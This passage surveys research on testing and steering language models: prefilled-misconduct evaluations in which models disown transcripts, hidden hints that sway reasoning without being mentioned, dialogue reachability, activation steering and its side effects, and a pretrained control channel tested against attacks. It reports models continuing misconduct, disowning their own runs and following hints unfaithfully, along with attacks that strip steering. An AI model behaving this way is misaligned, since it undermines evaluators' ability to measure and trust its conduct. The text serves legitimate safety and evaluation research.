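Suppose a model continues the misconduct in 40% of cases when it takes the transcript as its own and in 5% when it doesn't. If it disowns 88% of the transcripts, the test gives a rate of $0.12\times40\%+0.88\times5\%=9.2\%$, less than a quarter of the 40% the developer wants to measure. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts in a test of this kind, but only when asked afterwards, and nobody knows how much this affected its behaviour. The test also didn't compare these transcripts with serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had written itself, so some of the 88% may be a tendency to disown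 bad conduct.

Other transcripts show that such verdicts can easily be wrong. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every run, including most of its own successes. The testing software had also added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially.

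Removing an instruction from a transcript doesn't remove its influence either. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then deleted the hint and had the model continue from different points in that reasoning. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. No single sentence was responsible for most of the effect.

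Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection and resistance separately and making prefills more realistic. Testers can do the latter by resampling, which lets them build the transcript from steps the tested model would plausibly write. Resampling is less suitable for misconduct so rare that the model almost never writes the first step. Unrealistic prefills may be less of a problem in ordinary conversations, since openings from another model only moderately affected rates of misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed old chats.

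### A dialogue as a controlled process

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs a language model can reach, much as an engineer designing a thermostat first asks which temperatures the heating system can reach. They treat a dialogue as a system whose state is the text so far, starting from an opening $x_0$. At each turn, the user supplies an input $u_t$, the model replies, and a program measures a property of the reply, such as its length, as a value $y_t$.

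The reachable set is every value that some sequence of inputs can produce after $t$ turns from a given opening:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,t)=\{\,y:\ \text{some inputs } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\text{ give } y_t=y\,\}$$

The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every opening. In the experiments, a value counts if it is reachable from at least 90% of openings.

Nobody can try every input, so the method samples them. It divides the possible values into $N$ bands and ignores any band that a random dialogue hits with a probability below $p$. The chance that $m$ dialogues all miss a given band that counts is at most $(1-p)^m$, and the chance that they miss at least one such band is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

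$$m\ \ge\ \max\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

Applying the result requires no knowledge of the model's internals. For example, if the task is to write text with a requested formality between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the range divides into 10 bands. With $p=\delta=0.05$, the formula then requires 104 dialogues. In a check on one model, about 40 would have been enough.

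Estimating the controllable set takes more dialogues. If fewer than 90% of openings can reach a value, the probability that 66 random openings can all reach it is below $0.9^{66}$, or about 0.1%. All 66 estimates must also be right at once, so each needs 198 dialogues instead of 104, for a total of 13,068 dialogues at an overall confidence of 95%.

In one dialogue, the user gave Qwen3-4B five examples that varied in formality and asked for a "story" that was 25.65% formal. The model wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which a scoring model rated at 12.27%. After the user gave it the score and said this was too informal, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. In another dialogue the target was 96.31%, and each of the first four attempts scored above 99.6%. The model kept changing a word or two, and its fifth attempt was identical to its second.

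With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the complete range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Without examples, none of the three could. Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable when asked simply for an even or odd number, and it covered only 80% of string lengths from 1 to 10 characters. For average word length, the three models covered between 7% and 61% of the range. (That range has 80 bands, so even a perfectly obedient model would hit each one only 1.25% of the time, below the 5% the guarantee requires. This can't explain a result as low as 7%.)

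In these tests, small models were seldom fully controllable on simple tasks with the prompts used. The largest language model had 14 billion parameters, and control generally improved with size, so leading models may be much easier to control. A value outside the estimated set of reachable values can still occur, though rarely, under the chosen inputs, and a better prompt might produce it.

A model that can produce every value of an attribute may still not produce the one a user requests. Two image generators could produce the complete range of colour saturation, but their output barely correlated with the saturation requested (below 0.1). Cheng and colleagues therefore report how closely outputs follow requests as a separate measure. They also test one turn at a time. A model that reaches the right formality on turn 5 may lose it on turn 6, much as models lost an assigned character between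 reminders. A test of lasting control would need to measure whether the value stays within the tolerance on every later turn.

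## Control through internal activations and through pretraining

An instruction in the prompt can lose influence as the text grows. Someone with access to the network can instead use activation steering, which adds a "steering vector" to the network's activations at every token, so that the change is as strong on page 20 as on page 1.

### Building and adding a vector

To make a model write more formally, a researcher can run it on formal and informal examples, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

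$$v=\bar h_{\text{formal}}-\bar h_{\text{informal}}$$

While the model generates, the software replaces the activation $h_t$ at that layer with

$$h_t'=h_t+\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. The remaining layers continue from the altered activation. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers and that the averages were (2, 5) for formal text and (4, 1) for informal text. The vector is then (-2, 4), and at a strength of 0.5 it moves an activation of (3, 3) to (2, 5). Real activations have thousands of numbers. The weights stay the same, so the developer can switch the vector off at any time.

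The gap between training and use affects steering in two ways. Researchers often compute the vector from prepared text, but they apply it to text the model is still writing. Each altered prediction can also change a token, which then becomes input for everything that follows. By the chain rule, the difference between steered and ordinary text adds up over the tokens:

$$D(p_{\text{steered}}\,\|\,p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\text{steered prefixes}}\,[D_t]$$

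Here $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the steered and ordinary predictions at step $t$. If it averages 0.001 nats, the total is 0.1 nats after 100 tokens and 10 nats after 10,000. A typical steered text of 10,000 tokens is then about 22,000 times less likely under the ordinary model than under the steered one. Steering is supposed to change the text, so a large total isn't a fault in itself. But the vector came from activations on ordinary text, and a long steered answer may be unlike anything the researcher measured.

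### Which moment to record

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the method of steering fixed and varied only the activations that went into the vector. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards mentioning a subject such as coffee, writing in a style such as heavy use of emoji, refusing requests, or giving nonsensical answers. An attempt succeeded if a judge model found the behaviour and the answer was still readable. The table shows the average success rates:

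| What the model read | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The weakest vectors came from answers that show the behaviour. The cleanest comparison is between the top two figures in the middle column, which differ only in whether the answer was added to the instruction and question. Success was almost twice as high when the researchers recorded the activation just before the answer as just after it.

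The 42.6% seems to contradict this, since that average includes a complete answer. Ye and colleagues explain that an answer full of emoji contains many moments when the model is about to write another one, and the average includes those moments. When they removed the part of these vectors that pointed in the "about to act" direction, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

The researchers got better results by stopping a sentence just before the behaviour appeared. To steer towards dogs, they gave the model an instruction, three examples and an unfinished answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then gave it only the last question and the unfinished answer, and subtracted the resulting activation from the first one to remove whatever was unrelated to dogs. With simple averaging, this raised the success rate on Gemma-2-9B to 86.3%, compared with 60.1% for ordinary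 contrasting examples.

Ye and colleagues also tested 16 tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors taken from just before the answer again did far better than those taken from finished answers, but timing was not the only difference, because only the former came from text that contained an instruction or worked examples. All these scores are the best over many layers and strengths. The advantage over answer-only averages held on separate questions, but they did not test long outputs or conversations.

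### Fifty paragraphs of steering

Reasoning models often stop to check their work, typically with a word like "Wait". Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a vector that discourages this. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, a network described its activation in words. Vitenko replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue. A second network turned both descriptions back into activations, and the average difference between them, scaled to length 1, became the vector. The software adds it only at paragraph breaks:

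$$h_t'=h_t+\alpha\,\|h_t\|\,v$$

At $\alpha=1$, the added steering vector has the same magnitude as the activation. On the GSM8K test of school mathematics, steering at this strength shortened Qwen3-1.7B's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points. Random vectors of the same magnitude did not shorten the output on the easier GSM8K questions.

An earlier test with a similar vector measured whether the effect faded later in an answer. At every position up to the 50th paragraph, the vector removed 99–100% of the openings that expressed doubt. Among the 31st to 50th paragraphs, 46.8% opened with doubt in ordinary answers and none did in steered answers.

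The altered activations also stay in the model's memory of earlier tokens, where they could build up. To check this, Vitenko processed 789 steered answers twice, once with the vector and once without it, keeping the words the same. Right after a steered paragraph break, the vector typically made the chosen token hundreds of times more likely. Elsewhere, 99.1% of the token probabilities stayed within about 20% of their unsteered values. So in this case the stored activations had little effect, and steering affected later text mainly through the words the model had already written.

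The effect lasted, but Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on competition problems fell from 50% to 43%. Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters also lost 3 to 6 points on these problems. The 50-paragraph test used mostly easy problems. On the competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B also switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers. The count of doubts covers only English words, so it would miss any doubts expressed in Chinese.

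### Strong steering at every token

In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Assistant Axis, got much worse results when they steered whole answers. They made their vectors by contrasting the models' correct solutions within a length limit with all the models' other solutions. Like Vitenko, they scaled each vector to the activation's magnitude, but they added it at every token.

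The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions. The last column is for a student model that learned from a steered copy of itself and then ran without the steering vector.

| Model | Strength | No steering | Steered throughout | Student of a steered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4% | 13.8% | 44.0% |
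| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1% | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3% | 62.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 65.3% |

Differences in the strength and placement of the push may explain much of the conflict with Vitenko's result. Paragraph breaks make up about 3–5% of tokens, so a push of 1.0 at each break averages 0.03 to 0.05 per token. The two Qwen3 models received about that much here, and their accuracy barely changed. The two DeepSeek models received six to ten times as much.

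This comparison is rough, because the vectors had different purposes and a single large push may not act like many small ones. The two models that collapsed were also the only DeepSeek models, and they may tolerate steering less well than the others. Nobody tried several strengths on one of them over whole answers. Vitenko also measured how long an effect lasts, while Lu measured whether the answers are right, and a vector can keep its effect for 50 paragraphs and still make the mathematics worse.

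In a shorter test, the first model's vector raised the share of correct continuations from 26.6% to 66.0%. Lu and colleagues took solutions that were wrong, unfinished or over the length limit, kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each, and had the model continue. They also used this test to choose the vector's layer and strength. Each continuation could use 12,288 tokens, whereas the complete answers could run to 38,912, so some of the gain may have come from finishing sooner, which matters less with a higher limit. In the complete answers, the model also had to build on steered text from the first token.

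A steering vector is not safe to use throughout an answer just because it was computed from solutions the model wrote itself. The model wrote those solutions without steering, and steering leads it to write different text.

The last column of the table shows a way around this problem. The student writes without the vector, and the steered copy only predicts the next token at each point of the student's text. Its altered predictions never become its own input. This is on-policy distillation with a steered teacher, and it improved all five models, including the two that collapsed under direct steering. (On the first model, ordinary reinforcement learning also helped, reaching 70.8%.)

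Vitenko also trained a model on steered text, but with ordinary supervised examples. After learning from the shortest correct steered solutions, a Qwen3-8B student wrote 33% less than before, without the vector applied, and lost 0.9 points in accuracy. Learning from the shortest correct unsteered solutions hardly shortened its output.

### Fading the vector out

If constant steering does too much, a developer can apply it mainly at the start. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reduced the strength at each step $t$ according to

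$$\alpha_t=\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

With $\alpha=400$, $\omega=0.5$ and $k=4$, the strength falls from 400 at the first token to 25 at the third and about 1 at the eighth. Xie used the direction of a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, some with a recognisable meaning. At a constant high strength, the feature made the model repeat "Since Since Since". When the strength faded, the model started to reason step by step and then continued normally.

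On GSM8K, the fading vector raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B from 22.3% to 49.1%. Adding the word "to" instead raised it to 48.7%, and eight worked examples in the prompt raised it to 69.6%. The vector seems to have worked much like a prefill, by changing the first few words, which then influenced the rest of the answer because the model's output becomes its input.

Fading is less suitable for a property that every sentence must have, so for such tasks Xie kept the strength constant, at a lower level. The post-trained Gemma-2-9B then wrote entirely in lower case in 95.6% of cases when steered with a vector made from the difference between average activations, compared with 80.0% when given a direct instruction instead.

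### Inputs that resist, and behaviours that change as well

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using 36 sets of two-option questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat.

Braun found two signs of a reliable steering vector, both of which developers can check before they steer the model. First, the differences between the paired examples point in similar directions. If they don't, their average represents few of them well. Second, the positive and negative examples lie far apart along the vector. If they overlap, moving along the vector doesn't clearly take the model from one behaviour to the other. Changing the wording of the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked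 about equally well, so better wording alone is unlikely to make steering reliable. Braun concludes that some behaviours are too complex for a single direction to capture.

Even a reliable steering vector usually changes behaviours other than its target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered each of three models towards about 50 behaviours and had a judge model score the answers on 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. They applied each vector at five strengths and calculated how quickly each score changed with strength.

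For each steered behaviour, 22 to 33 of the possible side effects (33% to 50%) were statistically significant. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of usable strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which models became either more elaborate or more terse. So a developer who steers for initiative may also get longer explanations.

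Researchers often try to predict the side effects of steering by measuring the angle between two vectors, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. But steering towards A often affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A, and the angle can't capture this difference because it is the same both ways. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like these. The best angle-based measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector at right angles to the refusal vector can therefore still weaken refusals.

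Ong and colleagues instead learned from ordinary text how a change at one layer spreads to a later one, and combined this with detectors for each behaviour. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted whether steering would increase or decrease a behaviour in 68–78% of the cases their method flagged. These predictions are useful for deciding what to test, but roughly a fifth to a third of them are wrong.

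### A separate channel for control

All these methods change a model that has already learned to predict text. Castillo and colleagues instead trained a model, Mancelle-3B, to use a control signal from the start of pretraining. The signal describes the upcoming text and reaches the model through a channel separate from the text.

They prepared the training data as follows:

1. They cut documents into segments of about 256 tokens. At 15% of the cuts, they swapped in a continuation from another document, so that the preceding text was a poor guide to what came next.
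2. Another model, Gemma 3 4B, read each segment on its own, and a sparse autoencoder identified the features that were active in it.
3. The researchers discarded unclear features and merged similar ones, which reduced 65,536 features to 844 groups, each with a description in words.
4. For each segment, they marked some of the active groups as present and some of the inactive ones as absent. The number of marks varied at random.

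Mancelle has two connected networks. An encoder processes the marks, and a decoder predicts the text from both the preceding tokens and the encoder's output. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so nothing in the text can alter the encoder's representation of a given set of marks. If $f$ stands for the marks, the decoder learns to lower

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},f)$$

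The marks come from the text the model has to predict, so they reveal part of the answer. In the star-graph task, a revealed answer let models avoid learning to plan. Here the researchers reveal information on purpose, to make the model rely on the marks. Suppose the next segment is equally likely to be about baking or football. A mark that identifies the topic reduces the model's loss by $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. If the preceding text had already identified the topic, the mark would not reduce the loss, and training would not push the model to use it. The researchers swapped continuations to avoid this.

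During generation, the next segment doesn't exist yet, so the software can't extract marks from it. The decoder therefore also learns to predict which groups will be active in that segment. After each segment, the software marks the groups with the highest predictions as present and those with the lowest as absent, and the decoder writes the next segment from these marks. To steer the model, a user blends the predicted marks with marks for a desired concept, which can be derived from example texts or a one-sentence description.

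Later training on conversations included about 361,000 replies written around an arbitrary concept, to give the model practice in following such signals.

### Stronger under attack

The researchers compared Mancelle with other models by having each one answer ordinary instructions while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as electrical circuits. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 2. The table's last column shows how much of the concept score remained after another language model tried up to eight additions to the prompt to remove the concept.

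| Model and method | Concept | Following the instruction | Fluency | Concept score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 71% (at a lower strength) |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow steering prompts | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, ordinary prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 | 19% |

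The steering vector ruined Pythia's text at the strength that gave the model its highest concept score. Mancelle used concepts in its replies about as well as the prompted Qwen and SmolLM3 models, which were trained on over 20 times as many tokens, but its replies were less fluent than theirs.

The Pythia model trained to follow steering prompts is the most informative comparison, because it learned from the same steered conversations but had no separate channel. It scored higher than Mancelle on all three measures, so a separate channel isn't necessary for strong steering. Even after the attack, its concept score was 1.41, compared with 1.23 for Mancelle.

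The advantage of the channel appeared under more powerful attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed 21 of 47 concepts from the Pythia model and 2 of 37 from Mancelle. When attackers with access to the weights could feed in optimised numbers instead of ordinary tokens, the concept score fell to 0.56 for Pythia and 1.06 for Mancelle. (The comparison somewhat favours Pythia, which received its steering instructions in the same form in training and testing.)

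Pythia and Mancelle also differ in their pretraining data, so the researchers trained two smaller models on the same data, a 412-million-parameter version of Mancelle and a 399-million-parameter model without the channel. After the attacks, the smaller Mancelle's concept score was between 1.25 and 1.50, while the model without the channel scored at most 0.83. This is the best evidence that the channel and the training built around it make control more robust.

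The protection covers attacks through the text, but an attacker who can write into the model's internals weakens Mancelle's steering about as much as other kinds of steering. Mancelle is also a weak model by current standards, scoring 35% on the MMLU knowledge test compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B. Some of that weakness may come from repeating the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times during training. Labelling enough data to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining.

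### When the model sets its own controls

The channel has its own gap between training and use. In training, the marks describe the true next segment, but in use they come from the model's predictions, which can be wrong. A wrong mark affects the next segment, which affects the next set of marks, in the same kind of loop that causes exposure bias with tokens.

It also limits what the separation achieves. When a user sets the marks, the model no longer has to infer from the text what kind of document it is writing. When nobody sets them, the model predicts them from the text so far, so whoever wrote that text can influence them. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect that to require access to the weights. An ordinary conversation could also change the marks without any attacker. Steering blends the user's marks with predicted ones, so the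 earlier text may still have some influence on a steered model.

The tests were too short to show whether this leads to drift. Each reply had at most 128 tokens, and a segment in conversations is about 64 tokens long, so the model set its own marks only about twice per reply, compared with about 156 times in a 10,000-token answer. To test for drift, a researcher could have Mancelle write answers of that length with the concept's marks blended in throughout, only in the first few segments, or not at all. If the concept faded despite continuous steering, the model's own text would be overriding the channel. If it lasted after only a few steered segments, the model's text would be carrying it forward, much as it did with Xie's fading vector.
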